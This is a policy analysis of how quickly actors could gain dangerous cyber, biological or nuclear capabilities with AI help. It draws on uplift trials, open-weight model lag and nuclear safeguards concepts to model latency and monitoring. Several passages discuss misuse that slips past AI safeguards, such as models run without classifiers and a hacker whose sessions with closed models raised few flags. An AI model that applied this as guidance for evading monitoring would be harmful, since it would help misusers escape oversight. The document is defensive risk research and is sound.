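As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory. None appears to have measured the uplift from open-weight models or from models fine-tuned for the work. Active Site allowed only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues offered some models besides the closed ones they name, but they compared AI with no AI, so their result can't show what an open model alone would add.

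Most recent tests of newer systems do not involve human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes biology tests in which the model, working alone, predicts the results of unpublished experiments and carries out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. Such tests help show whether the advice has improved, but the novices in the 2025 trials often achieved less with a model than the model could alone.

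Results from 2025 may not hold for current models. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reports that when two Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, most had failed or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. A trial result might last longer than a finding about a model alone, because novices' manual skills do not improve with each model release. Any effect of wrong advice from the model is the part of the result most likely to have changed.

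The Active Site trial used closed models, but its results are more relevant to people with downloaded weights than that suggests. The models ran without safety classifiers, much as an open model would. One of them was o3, which a fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched on SecureBio's biology tests in August 2025, so anyone able to do that fine-tuning could already get some of the help that the AI group received. Open models have improved considerably since then, so the estimate of 1.42 is probably too low for today's best open models, though nobody has measured by how much.

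A new trial would take months to provide that measurement. The Active Site trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost eight months later, in February 2026. At the recent pace of open releases, the best downloadable model after a similar delay would probably be stronger than the closed models the participants had used.

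## Turning uplift into time to capability

Active Site's trial showed how much more often beginners succeed at laboratory tasks with AI than without it. Latency is a length of time, so a success rate has to be converted into time before anyone can compare it with a nuclear estimate. The other measures of how close an actor is to a dangerous capability need similar care, because each has its own unit and end point.

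| Measure | What it measures | Unit | Compared with | End point | Treatment of uncertainty | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear indexes | Industries, skills and plants a country has | Points, or an arbitrary scale | Other countries | None | None in simple counts, a range in statistical versions | Proxies that miss the bottleneck |
| Nuclear time estimates | Time from the decision to a weapon, or to its material | Weeks or years | Often nothing, sometimes other technical routes | Material for one weapon, or a finished weapon | Single figures, ranges or simulated spreads | Reading time to material as time to a weapon |
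| Open-model lag | Delay before open weights match a closed model | Months | The closed frontier | An equal test score | Intervals for averages, and differences between tests | Treating a model's score as its user's ability |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | The most that testers can get from the weights | Per cent of tasks | Other models or human experts | The best score within a budget | Margins for scores, none for untried methods | Reading a lower bound as a ceiling |
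| Uplift trials | What people achieve with AI | Ratio of success rates | Usually the internet alone | A finished task within a set period | Confidence intervals, often wide | Treating one task as a whole project |

Only two of the five measures, nuclear time estimates and the open-model lag, are expressed in units of time. Only the nuclear estimates fit Sweeney and colleagues' definition of latency, because the open-model lag ends when the weights are released. Expressing the AI measures as time to capability requires knowing which steps a project needs, how long each attempt takes and how often attempts succeed.

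### From success rates to weeks

The conversion below is an original one and does not come from a published source. Suppose a project has several steps that must happen in order. An attempt at a step takes d weeks and succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the actor tries the same step again. A step that works one time in five takes five attempts on average, so each step takes d/p weeks on average, and

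expected time = d₁/p₁ + d₂/p₂ + … + dₙ/pₙ

Take an invented project with three steps. Each attempt at design takes 4 weeks and succeeds half the time. Preparation also takes 4 weeks but succeeds one time in five, and production takes 8 weeks and succeeds one time in ten. The expected time is

4/0.5 + 4/0.2 + 8/0.1 = 8 + 20 + 80 = 108 weeks

Now suppose that an AI model doubles the chance of success at just one step:

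| What the model changes | Expected time | Saving | Projects finished within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108 weeks | | 26% |
| Design, from 0.5 to 1 | 104 weeks | 4 weeks | 29% |
| Preparation, from 0.2 to 0.4 | 98 weeks | 10 weeks | 34% |
| Production, from 0.1 to 0.2 | 68 weeks | 40 weeks | 45% |

A trial of any one of these steps would give the same risk ratio of 2, but the time saved ranges from 4 to 40 weeks, depending on the step. Doubling a step's success rate halves the time spent on it, so it saves the most time on the step that was taking the actor longest.

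A benchmark that averaged the three steps would rate help with design above help with production, although help with design saves a tenth as much time. The average chance of success is 27 per cent. Doubling the chance at design raises the average to 43 per cent, while doubling it at production raises the average to only 30 per cent, so help with design would look five times as valuable.

The formula can also convert the uncertainty in a trial's result into a range of expected times. The pooled estimate from Active Site's trial is that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If AI had that effect at every step of the invented project, the expected time would fall from 108 weeks to 76. At the two ends of the interval, it would be 146 weeks or 42. (The 42-week figure treats design as certain to succeed, since a probability can't exceed 1.) The trial measured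 success over several weeks instead of per attempt, so these figures are not a forecast for any real project. They do show that the best available evidence on uplift is compatible with AI cutting an actor's latency by more than half or increasing it.

If p is zero at any step, the expected time is infinite, however much the model helps with other steps. If some steps can run in parallel, adding up the times for every step overestimates the total, so the analyst needs the longest chain of dependent tasks instead, as in Harney's network for a first nuclear weapon.

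### Published models with some of the same parts

As of December 2026, no published index appears to apply nuclear latency measures to people or groups who hold AI models. The closest in name is a proposal from OpenAI. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that capacity coming online. They reason that a country with many scattered chips might be slower in a crisis than a rival that has integrated its computing with its military and intelligence services.

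The proposal covers only states and gives no estimates for any country. Like breakout time, it measures only the time until the resource is ready. A state might mobilise its chips in a week and still need a year to do anything decisive with them. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question how far AI will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological threats. That is much closer to the question a latency estimate would have to answer.

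Risk models for cyber attacks come closer in structure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They build each one from a public catalogue of the tactics that attackers use, following the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The result is a sum of money per year:

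expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary tactic works, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each tactic. The models do not estimate time to capability, but two of their inputs could be used to do so. If an actor makes f attempts a year and each succeeds with probability P, the average wait for a first success is roughly 1/(f × P) years. With four attempts a year and a 5 per cent chance of success each time, the wait would be five years. If AI doubled both numbers, it would be 15 months. This estimate leaves out the time a newcomer needs before a first attempt, since the baseline data describe people who already carry out attacks.

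Multiplying and adding rest on different ideas of what a failure costs. In the 108-week project, the actor keeps a finished design when production fails. Suppose instead that any failure sends the actor back to the beginning. Only 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of attempts would then get all the way through. An average attempt would last 6.8 weeks, because most fail early, and

expected time = 6.8 / 0.01 = 680 weeks

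That is 13 years instead of two, from the same probabilities. It also matters much less which step the model helps with. Doubling the chance of success at design would save 200 weeks, and doubling it at production would save 340. Real projects are probably somewhere in between. A programmer still has the working code after a failed test, but an intruder thrown out of a network may have to find another way in. A biologist whose batch of cells spoils may lose only the last month's work.

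The estimates that go into such models are also very uncertain. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and each had to give about 50 estimates for a single type of attack. For the other eight types, a language model simulated five experts. For the one type that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raised total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities and disagreed about quantities, such as the number of attackers. That is mildly encouraging for estimates of latency, which don't depend on the number of attackers, although they do depend on attempt times.

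With the AI models of late 2025, estimated risk rose for seven of the nine types of attack and fell for two. Murray and colleagues attribute the falls partly to how the simulated experts handled uncertainty, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also point out that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. Success rates based on such reports would be too high, which would make latencies calculated from them too short.

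### Giving up, learning and getting caught

The 108-week figure applies to an actor who never stops trying, but most would stop at some point. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by combining two curves. One gives a novice's chance of succeeding within a given time, P(T ≤ t), and the other describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts a project as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

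The invented project has a 4.5 per cent chance of finishing within six months, 26 per cent within a year and 61 per cent within two years. Suppose half of all actors give up after six months, 40 per cent after a year and 10 per cent after two years. The share who succeed is

0.5 × 4.5% + 0.4 × 26% + 0.1 × 61% ≈ 19%

If a model doubles the chance at production, the share rises to 31 per cent. This figure is often more useful to a policymaker than the average time, because it accounts for people who would have given up before 108 weeks. It could still be too low, since quick early progress may persuade some actors to persist for longer. Clymer and colleagues assume that an AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious values.

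The model is designed for closed services, where safeguards delay users and so shift the success curve to the right. Someone who downloads weights with the safeguards already removed avoids that delay. In a simulation where all safeguards suddenly collapsed, using example figures, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold because attackers still had to carry out their projects. A similar lag should follow the release of dangerous weights, but their developer could not use it to restrict access, as the developer of a closed model could.

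Another assumption is that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next, but Active Site's results suggest otherwise. Nine people across the two groups succeeded at both cloning and virus production. Given how many succeeded at each task, only about four would have managed both if the two had been unrelated. This is partly because people who dropped out failed at everything, but ability and persistence probably also carried over from one task to the other. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a moderate correlation (0.4) between cell culture and virus production, which raised the expected completion rate without AI from 13 to 18.8 per cent.

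When actors differ in ability, their average chance of success gives a misleading estimate of how long they will need. Suppose each production attempt takes eight weeks, and half of all actors have a 15 per cent chance of success at each attempt while the other half have 5 per cent. The average chance is 10 per cent, which would suggest 80 weeks. But the more capable half need 53 weeks on average and the others need 160, so the overall mean is 107. The 80-week estimate is too short for actors as a whole and too long for the more capable ones, who are the greater worry.

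Each step's chance of success should also come from people who have reached that step, which is how Murray and colleagues framed the question for their experts. Active Site's ratio of 1.54 for virus production counts everyone who started the trial, but participants could try this task only after succeeding at cell culture. Among those who reached it, 14 of 53 succeeded with AI and nine of 42 without it, a ratio of 1.23. Using 1.54 in a chain that already includes cell culture would count the same benefit twice. The 1.23 ratio is also imperfect, because the people who reached the task were no longer a random sample, and those with AI had often reached it sooner.

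The formula gives the tenth attempt the same chance of success as the first, although people learn from failure. If the chance of success at the production step started at 10 per cent and rose by 10 points after each failure, the step would take 29 weeks on average instead of 80, and the whole project would take 57. Hackers benefit in a similar way when a method that worked once works again later in the same attack. Ignoring learning therefore makes latency look longer than it is. It may also exaggerate what AI adds, because some of AI's help replaces lessons people would soon have learned from their own mistakes.

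Effort can also change. An actor who makes five production attempts at once has a 41 per cent chance that at least one works, which cuts the step from 80 weeks to about 20. For a digital task, this may only require running more copies of the model. In a laboratory, it requires more benches, materials and trained staff, and extra labour does not make cells grow faster. The same improvement in a model could therefore shorten a digital project far more than a biological one.

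The risk of getting caught makes an actor less likely to succeed. The invented project takes 17 attempts on average. If each attempt carries a 5 per cent risk of an arrest that ends the project, 53 per cent of actors are caught before they finish. Doubling the chance of success at the production step lowers that share to 43 per cent, because the actor needs fewer attempts. A model can therefore make success more likely both by saving time and by reducing exposure to arrest. Open weights may also lower the risk per attempt. Tse and colleagues note that once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or detect patterns of abuse.

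These corrections don't cancel out predictably. Learning and parallel work shorten the estimate, restarts lengthen it, and some actors never finish because they are arrested or give up. The 108-week estimate is a poor basis for predicting a date and is best used to compare forms of help for the same project, since many of the errors affect both sides of that comparison.

### Trials that already measure time

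A trial that records when people finish a task measures d/p without estimating d and p separately. The difference in time taken between its two groups is the change in latency for that step. In Active Site's trial, one of the few to directly measure a change in latency caused by AI, cell culture took six days less on average with AI.

The result depends on the choice of average. The two groups' medians are 14 days apart, more than twice the six-day figure, which only includes time up to the end of the trial. Neither group has a median for cloning or virus production, because fewer than half of each group succeeded. A longer trial would show how much of the difference lasts.

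Participants could also divide their time among several tasks, so the days they took over one include hours they spent on others. Hong and colleagues therefore treat completion time as a sign of overall efficiency rather than speed on a single task. They report that people who succeeded at cell culture needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without it, and those who succeeded at measuring small volumes needed five and eight. These differences suggest that AI raised the chance of success per attempt, but we can't tell from a median whether the fourth attempt was more likely to work than the first.

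For a trial to support a full estimate of latency, researchers would need to record the length and result of every attempt, the hours spent on each task, and how far each failure set the participant back. They would also need to record when participants lost interest, and ask those who ran out of time whether they would have continued. Participants would have to use the product of each step in the next, as in a real project. Researchers would also have to time the work that Hong and colleagues left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. For a dangerous capability, they could measure some of this with harmless substitutes but would have to estimate the rest.

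Most of these records would cost little compared with running the trial. Joining the steps is the expensive part, because so few people reach the end. Some participants could instead start halfway, with the earlier steps already done for them. This would give better estimates for the late steps, though perhaps too favorable, since these participants would not have had to complete the earlier steps themselves.

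### Waiting for someone else's model

An actor who lacks a capability today does not have to build it. If closed models already have it, an open model will probably follow, and the actor can download that one and adapt it. Latency is then the shorter of two times:

latency = min(own development time, open-model lag + adaptation time)

AISI's cyber lag is 4 to 7 months, so if adaptation takes another two months, the second route takes 6 to 9 months. An actor who would need two years alone is better off waiting, and has a latency of 6 to 9 months without doing any research. A team that could do the work in four months gains nothing by waiting.

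This version counts from the day a closed frontier model first reaches the capability. If that happened three months ago, 3 to 6 months remain. If it hasn't happened yet, the analyst has to add the time until it does, which is much harder to estimate than the lag. The second route also disappears if the leading open developers stop publishing their weights.

A better model helps with only some of the steps in most projects. Suppose the model that arrives in 6 to 9 months would double the chance of success at the production step of the 108-week project. An actor who does nothing until then will finish in about 94 to 107 weeks, hardly sooner than one who starts now with today's tools, while an actor who works on design and preparation in the meantime will finish in about 74 to 83 weeks. The greatest danger may therefore come from people who have completed every step except one that the next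 release makes easier.

Waiting a month makes sense only if it shortens the remaining work by more than a month. When models improve quickly, that condition can hold for a long time, so an actor that waits may show no activity while its latency falls. States seeking nuclear weapons have had no comparable option, because they could not count on a rival to give away its enriched uranium six months after producing it.

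### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Because weights can be copied freely, the fastest group can shorten the time every other group needs. Suppose ten groups work independently on the invented project, each with a 4.5 per cent chance of finishing within six months. The chance that at least one finishes is 37 per cent. If the project is to produce a fine-tuned model, and the first group to finish publishes it, the latency of the other nine falls to the time they need to download it and put it to use. Estimating each actor's latency separately, as in the nuclear studies, does not account for this.

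AI also has more relevant actors than nuclear weapons do, and they are harder to list. Jo and Gartzke's nuclear index could cover every relevant actor with 192 countries. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern, so a list for AI would have to include small groups and perhaps individuals. Nobody can count them, so an estimate has to describe types of actor instead. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that regulation faces a related problem, because small models, hidden models, decentralised training and open weights will make rules designed for large, trackable computing clusters less effective.

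The end point is also less definite. Everyone can date a nuclear test, but a benchmark score does not mark the day on which an actor becomes able to shut down a power grid. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds much of value in Cold War thinking, but lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear comparison.

Whether the actor can do so also depends on the grid. Defenders can repair the flaws that an attack needs, so the chance of success at a step can fall while the attacker is still working on it. If new defences cut the chance at production from 10 to 5 per cent, that step would take 160 weeks instead of 80. Tse and colleagues judge the risk of an open release by four factors: the model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it, the setting in which they use it and the resilience of society. Governments have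 sabotaged and bombed nuclear programmes, but they cannot change how uranium fissions. A latency estimate for cyber attacks can go out of date when either the attackers or the target's defences improve, so it should state when each was assessed.

### Where a physical bottleneck restores it

The comparison works much better when a project has a physical step that no model can perform. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design and conceal a bomb. But it attributes the low odds of undetected proliferation since the Cold War to the difficulty of getting fissile material, which better design advice does not supply, and to the visibility of large nuclear plants.

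Suppose the production stage of the 108-week project is physical and AI has no effect on it. Even a model that made design and preparation instant and certain to succeed would save only 28 weeks, leaving 80. The actor's latency would then depend mainly on access to equipment and materials, as it does for a state seeking a bomb, and the open-model lag would matter much less. An actor who wants to train a frontier model from scratch is similarly limited by access to chips.

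Biological projects probably lie between the two extremes. They need a laboratory, supplies and practical skill. But a laboratory is far smaller and easier to hide than an enrichment plant, and AI may help people acquire some of the skill. An analyst would have to find out how much of a project's time is spent on steps that a model can't shorten, but no published trial has measured this for a complete project.

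Physical steps also give governments something to control after the weights have spread. In the same example, a restriction on materials that halved the chance of success at production would add 80 weeks, nearly three times as much as AI could save on everything else.

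## What outsiders can observe about who is close

The 108-week project used invented success rates, but an estimate for a real actor needs information about that actor's materials, skills and progress. Nuclear inspectors have a legal right to some of this information, because states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. People who hold AI models have made no such promise, so analysts have to rely on traces such as downloads, chip rentals, purchases and arrests.

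### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

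| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, in chemical compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the isotope a weapon needs. By the last estimate, Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of it, or 10.6 significant quantities.

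How often inspectors visit depends partly on conversion times. The IAEA uses the term "detection time" for the time available to notice a step towards a weapon. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the detection time should roughly match the conversion time, although the agency may accept a longer one in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared activity. A yearly check might be just in time for natural uranium, but it would come many months too late for highly enriched uranium.

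The conversion times are short because they are estimates for a state that has already built every facility, tested every process and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. That assumption is sensible for planning inspections, but it makes the times a poor estimate of most states' latency.

Nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and use seals, cameras and environmental samples to check that nobody has moved material between visits. They look for single large removals and for small ones that add up. These methods work best at declared sites. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and its discovery led to an agreement that gives them wider access in states that consent. Elsewhere they depend partly on satellite images and intelligence from governments.

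### Could AI help to hide a weapons programme?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog argue that detection of nuclear weapons programs may become less reliable. A state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, so outsiders have mostly watched for the large plants that produce the nuclear material. AI could replace some specialists and, combined with 3D printing, could let a state make some parts it would otherwise have to import. Companies improve general AI models quickly because customers pay for them, whereas governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis.

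AI can help the inspectors too, by searching satellite images and trade records for anomalies. Allison and Herzog also cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who doubts that states will easily build new technologies into a nuclear programme.

They explore the contest with a simulation. It gives concealment a starting score of 20 and detection a score of 50, and the chance of catching a secret attempt depends on the gap between them:

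gap = concealment score − detection score

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

In the simulation, concealment at first doubles every 36, 25 or 7 months, depending on the scenario, and levels off at 120. Detection gains five points in year three and four more in year seven. In a "moonshot" version, detection gains 32 points over six years and becomes more sensitive to the gap. The simulation assumes that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. In some runs, the attempt rate rises as much as fourfold once concealment is far ahead.

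The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Concealment doubles every | Usual detection | Moonshot | Usual detection, rising attempts | Moonshot, rising attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost removes the risk if concealment improves slowly, but barely changes it if concealment improves very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case, governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

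The percentages depend heavily on the assumed number of attempts. At 0.05 attempts a year, the average is half an attempt in ten years. At least 10 per cent of attempts are detected however good AI becomes, so the expected number of undetected attempts is at most 0.45, and the chance of at least one is at most 36 per cent. The fastest scenario is already close to that limit at that rate, and it reaches 76 per cent only because more states decide to try.

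The evidence for the attempt rate is thin. Outsiders discovered four secret programmes between 1991 and 2024, or two excluding those that began before 1991, which gives a rate of 0.11 or 0.06 a year. Both figures omit undiscovered programmes. The starting scores also make detection practically certain at first, although Allison and Herzog chose the formula's slope to reflect inspectors' target detection rate of 90 per cent. They describe the model as a way to structure the analysis, not as a forecast, and it is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

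### Downloads

Very few people have a reason to own separated plutonium, so possession alone is a strong signal. But downloading a popular AI model is ordinary. A hosting site's download count does not show whether a downloader can fine-tune a model, has a laboratory or wishes anyone harm. It is also a poor measure of how many people have the model, since software may fetch the same file repeatedly and one person can pass a copy to many others.

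Even much better information would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million people download a model and 20 of them are planning serious harm. A screening method that flagged 90 per cent of the 20 and 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 18 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 500 of those flagged would be dangerous. These figures are invented, but no download record is nearly that accurate.

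Analysts can still use download counts to tell, for example, when many people have a version of a model with its safeguards removed.

### Rented chips

Computing power is easier to observe because large amounts of it sit in data centres with owners, customers and bills. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could rent them abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion that export controls did not cover cloud computing. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

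Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already provided such computing have 90 days to get a licence.

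"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A company that trains frontier models from scratch needs far more than that. Licence applications and customer checks could therefore help the US government estimate the latency of a large Chinese developer. But such developers are already well known, and records of rented chips do not show what the developers run in their own data centres.

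Most smaller actors would stay below the threshold even if the rule applied to them. Running GLM-5.3 takes about ten chips, just over 1 per cent of the threshold. DeepSeek used 512 chips of similar speed to post-train R1, about two thirds of the threshold. Since the threshold limits how much computing a customer has at one time, someone with 750 chips could repeat all of that post-training in just over eight days. The rule also leaves out individuals and groups based in most of the world, including the United States.

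The rule formally abolished an earlier, never-enforced export category for certain AI model weights. American export controls on AI now focus on chips. This makes sense for slowing a rival developer, but it provides almost no information about someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model.

### Purchases, banned accounts and incidents

For a project with a physical bottleneck, purchase records are the closest equivalent to the nuclear inspectors' accounts. Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks on DNA orders among the measures that would make society more resilient. An unusual order can show that someone has moved from asking questions to preparing physical work. But it may come from a legitimate laboratory, and someone who already works in one may not need to order anything unusual. A purely digital attack may involve no suspicious purchase.

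Companies that run closed models can observe more because they see users' questions. They can ban accounts and choose to report how many they banned. But that number depends on how hard the company looked as well as on how many people misused the model.

A case from June 2026 shows how much a provider can miss. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker of limited skill who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged ten violations in total across more than 1,000 sessions. Uren says this is because criminal hacking and authorised security testing look alike unless one knows the user's intent.

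Researchers at OALABS identified the hacker because they obtained his working files from a hacked server he was using, where he had also edited his CV. A more careful attacker might have stayed anonymous, so known incidents probably overrepresent careless people. This could make AI-assisted attackers as a group look less skilled than they are. Uren adds that the hacker could now get the same automation from an open model on his own computer, in which case no provider would get even the ten warnings.

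Outsiders may also learn about AI use very late. In interviews in 2025 and 2026, former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said the group had begun using AI years earlier (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). A count of public incidents would have missed this.

Analysts also have to decide which uses to look for. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks as much attention as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to do so. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will adopt AI opportunistically and that the effects will accumulate, without a sudden revolution. If so, analysts may learn more from records of small incidents than from waiting for a spectacular one.

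### Ability and intent

When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire weapons material, it does not judge whether the state intends to follow any of them. Separating ability from intent is also useful for AI, because tests, staff and equipment are evidence of ability, while messages, past conduct and political aims are evidence of intent. A well-equipped vaccine laboratory may have a short latency for a dangerous biological project without wishing to attempt one.

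To estimate risk, an analyst needs to know how many people have both the ability and the intent to carry out an attack, and multiplying the two percentages gives that number only if ability and intent are unrelated. Suppose one million people have a model's weights, 10,000 of them could carry out a certain attack within a year, and 1,000 would like to. If ability and intent are unrelated, about ten people have both. If everyone with the intent also has the ability, the number is 1,000, and if none of them do, it is zero. An analyst could not work out which number is right from separate surveys of ability and intent, however accurate they were.

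The overlap can also change, because a better model gives some willing people the ability they lacked, and an easier attack may tempt people who would not have tried a hard one. Allison and Herzog assume the second effect for states when they let the attempt rate rise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of a successful attack. It treats a rise in the success rate as more certain than a rise in attempts. This is reasonable because researchers can test a model's abilities but can rarely observe how people decide to attack.

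An organisation's structure sometimes suggests which tools it will want. Broekaret and Clarke point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised and inspire attackers who act alone, so tools that make planning easier are especially useful to them. This gives reason to expect these groups to adopt AI, but it doesn't show which member will use it or for what.

### When the actors are thousands of unknown people

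Nobody can list the people who might misuse an AI model, so the estimate has to be a distribution rather than a ranking. It shows roughly how many people of each type would try and how likely they are to succeed within a given time. The next table uses invented numbers for one kind of digital attack.

| Type of actor | People or groups that try each year | Chance of success within a year | Expected successes |
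|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Trained individuals | 50 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Organised groups | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |

A ranking by chance of success would put the organised groups first, since each is 200 times as likely to succeed as a novice. Yet all three types contribute equally to the total of 0.3 expected successes, which means a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. If a new model doubled each novice's chance of success, that 26 per cent would rise to 33 per cent. If there were 10,000 novices instead of 1,000, each with the original chance of success, it would rise to 70 per cent. In this example, miscounting the novices affects the estimate much more than the new model does.

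GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies this approach to a real threat. Its six-parameter model starts with the number of actors who have both the resources and the intent, then includes their technical and operational success rates, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths. Because there have been few relevant attacks, the report also draws on comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. Starting with actors who have both resources and intent avoids multiplying figures from two unrelated surveys, but someone still has to estimate how many such actors there are.

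Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see, and their method could help here. It compares two lists that were compiled independently:

estimated population = (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both

Suppose AI companies ban 200 people for attempted hacking, police identify 50 AI-assisted hackers, and five people are on both lists. The estimate is 200 × 50 / 5 = 2,000 hackers. It would be too low if some people were good at avoiding both lists, and careful attackers who run open models at home probably are. The companies and the police would also have to share enough information to match names.

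Where even such lists are missing, *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests having one group write detailed disaster scenarios, then having insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. This produces a distribution and forces people to state their assumptions. The method does not supply the missing data, so the result can be no better than the underwriters' judgement.

### Proposals for monitoring, and nine predictions

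For models that people have already downloaded, Tse and colleagues recommend monitoring indirect signals. Developers could study the misuse of similar closed models, since people probably misuse open ones in similar ways. They could monitor altered versions on public hosting sites and share warnings and incident reports. They could embed watermarks or "fingerprints" in a model to help trace models derived from it, although these are harder to preserve in open models.

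Such signals are better at revealing types of misuse than at identifying the people responsible. An altered model kept private would not appear on a hosting site, and people who choose open models to avoid being watched may behave differently from users of closed ones. The framework makes no falsifiable forecast, but researchers could still test its signals by checking, after each serious incident, whether any had given a warning and how often the same signal had been a false alarm.

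The Belfer Center study of October 2026, which Juelich co-wrote, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine "falsifiable predictions" about how that attack may happen.

Predictions about the first attack can't be fully checked until it happens. Investigators would then have to agree that it was "major" and that AI had contributed to it, which could be difficult if the attacker used an open model and left no records. Even a high score would be modest evidence. If the nine predictions were independent and each had an even chance of coming true by luck, at least seven would come true 9 per cent of the time. Predictions about a single event are seldom independent, so the chance of a high score by luck could be greater than that.

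The predictions also describe how an attack will happen rather than how soon a given actor could carry one out, so they would not test an estimate of latency. Forecasts with dates would be more useful for that. For example, researchers could predict how many of the AI-assisted intrusions that police investigate next year will involve open models, or how long after a model's release the first confirmed misuse will come. They could check such forecasts every year without waiting for a catastrophe.
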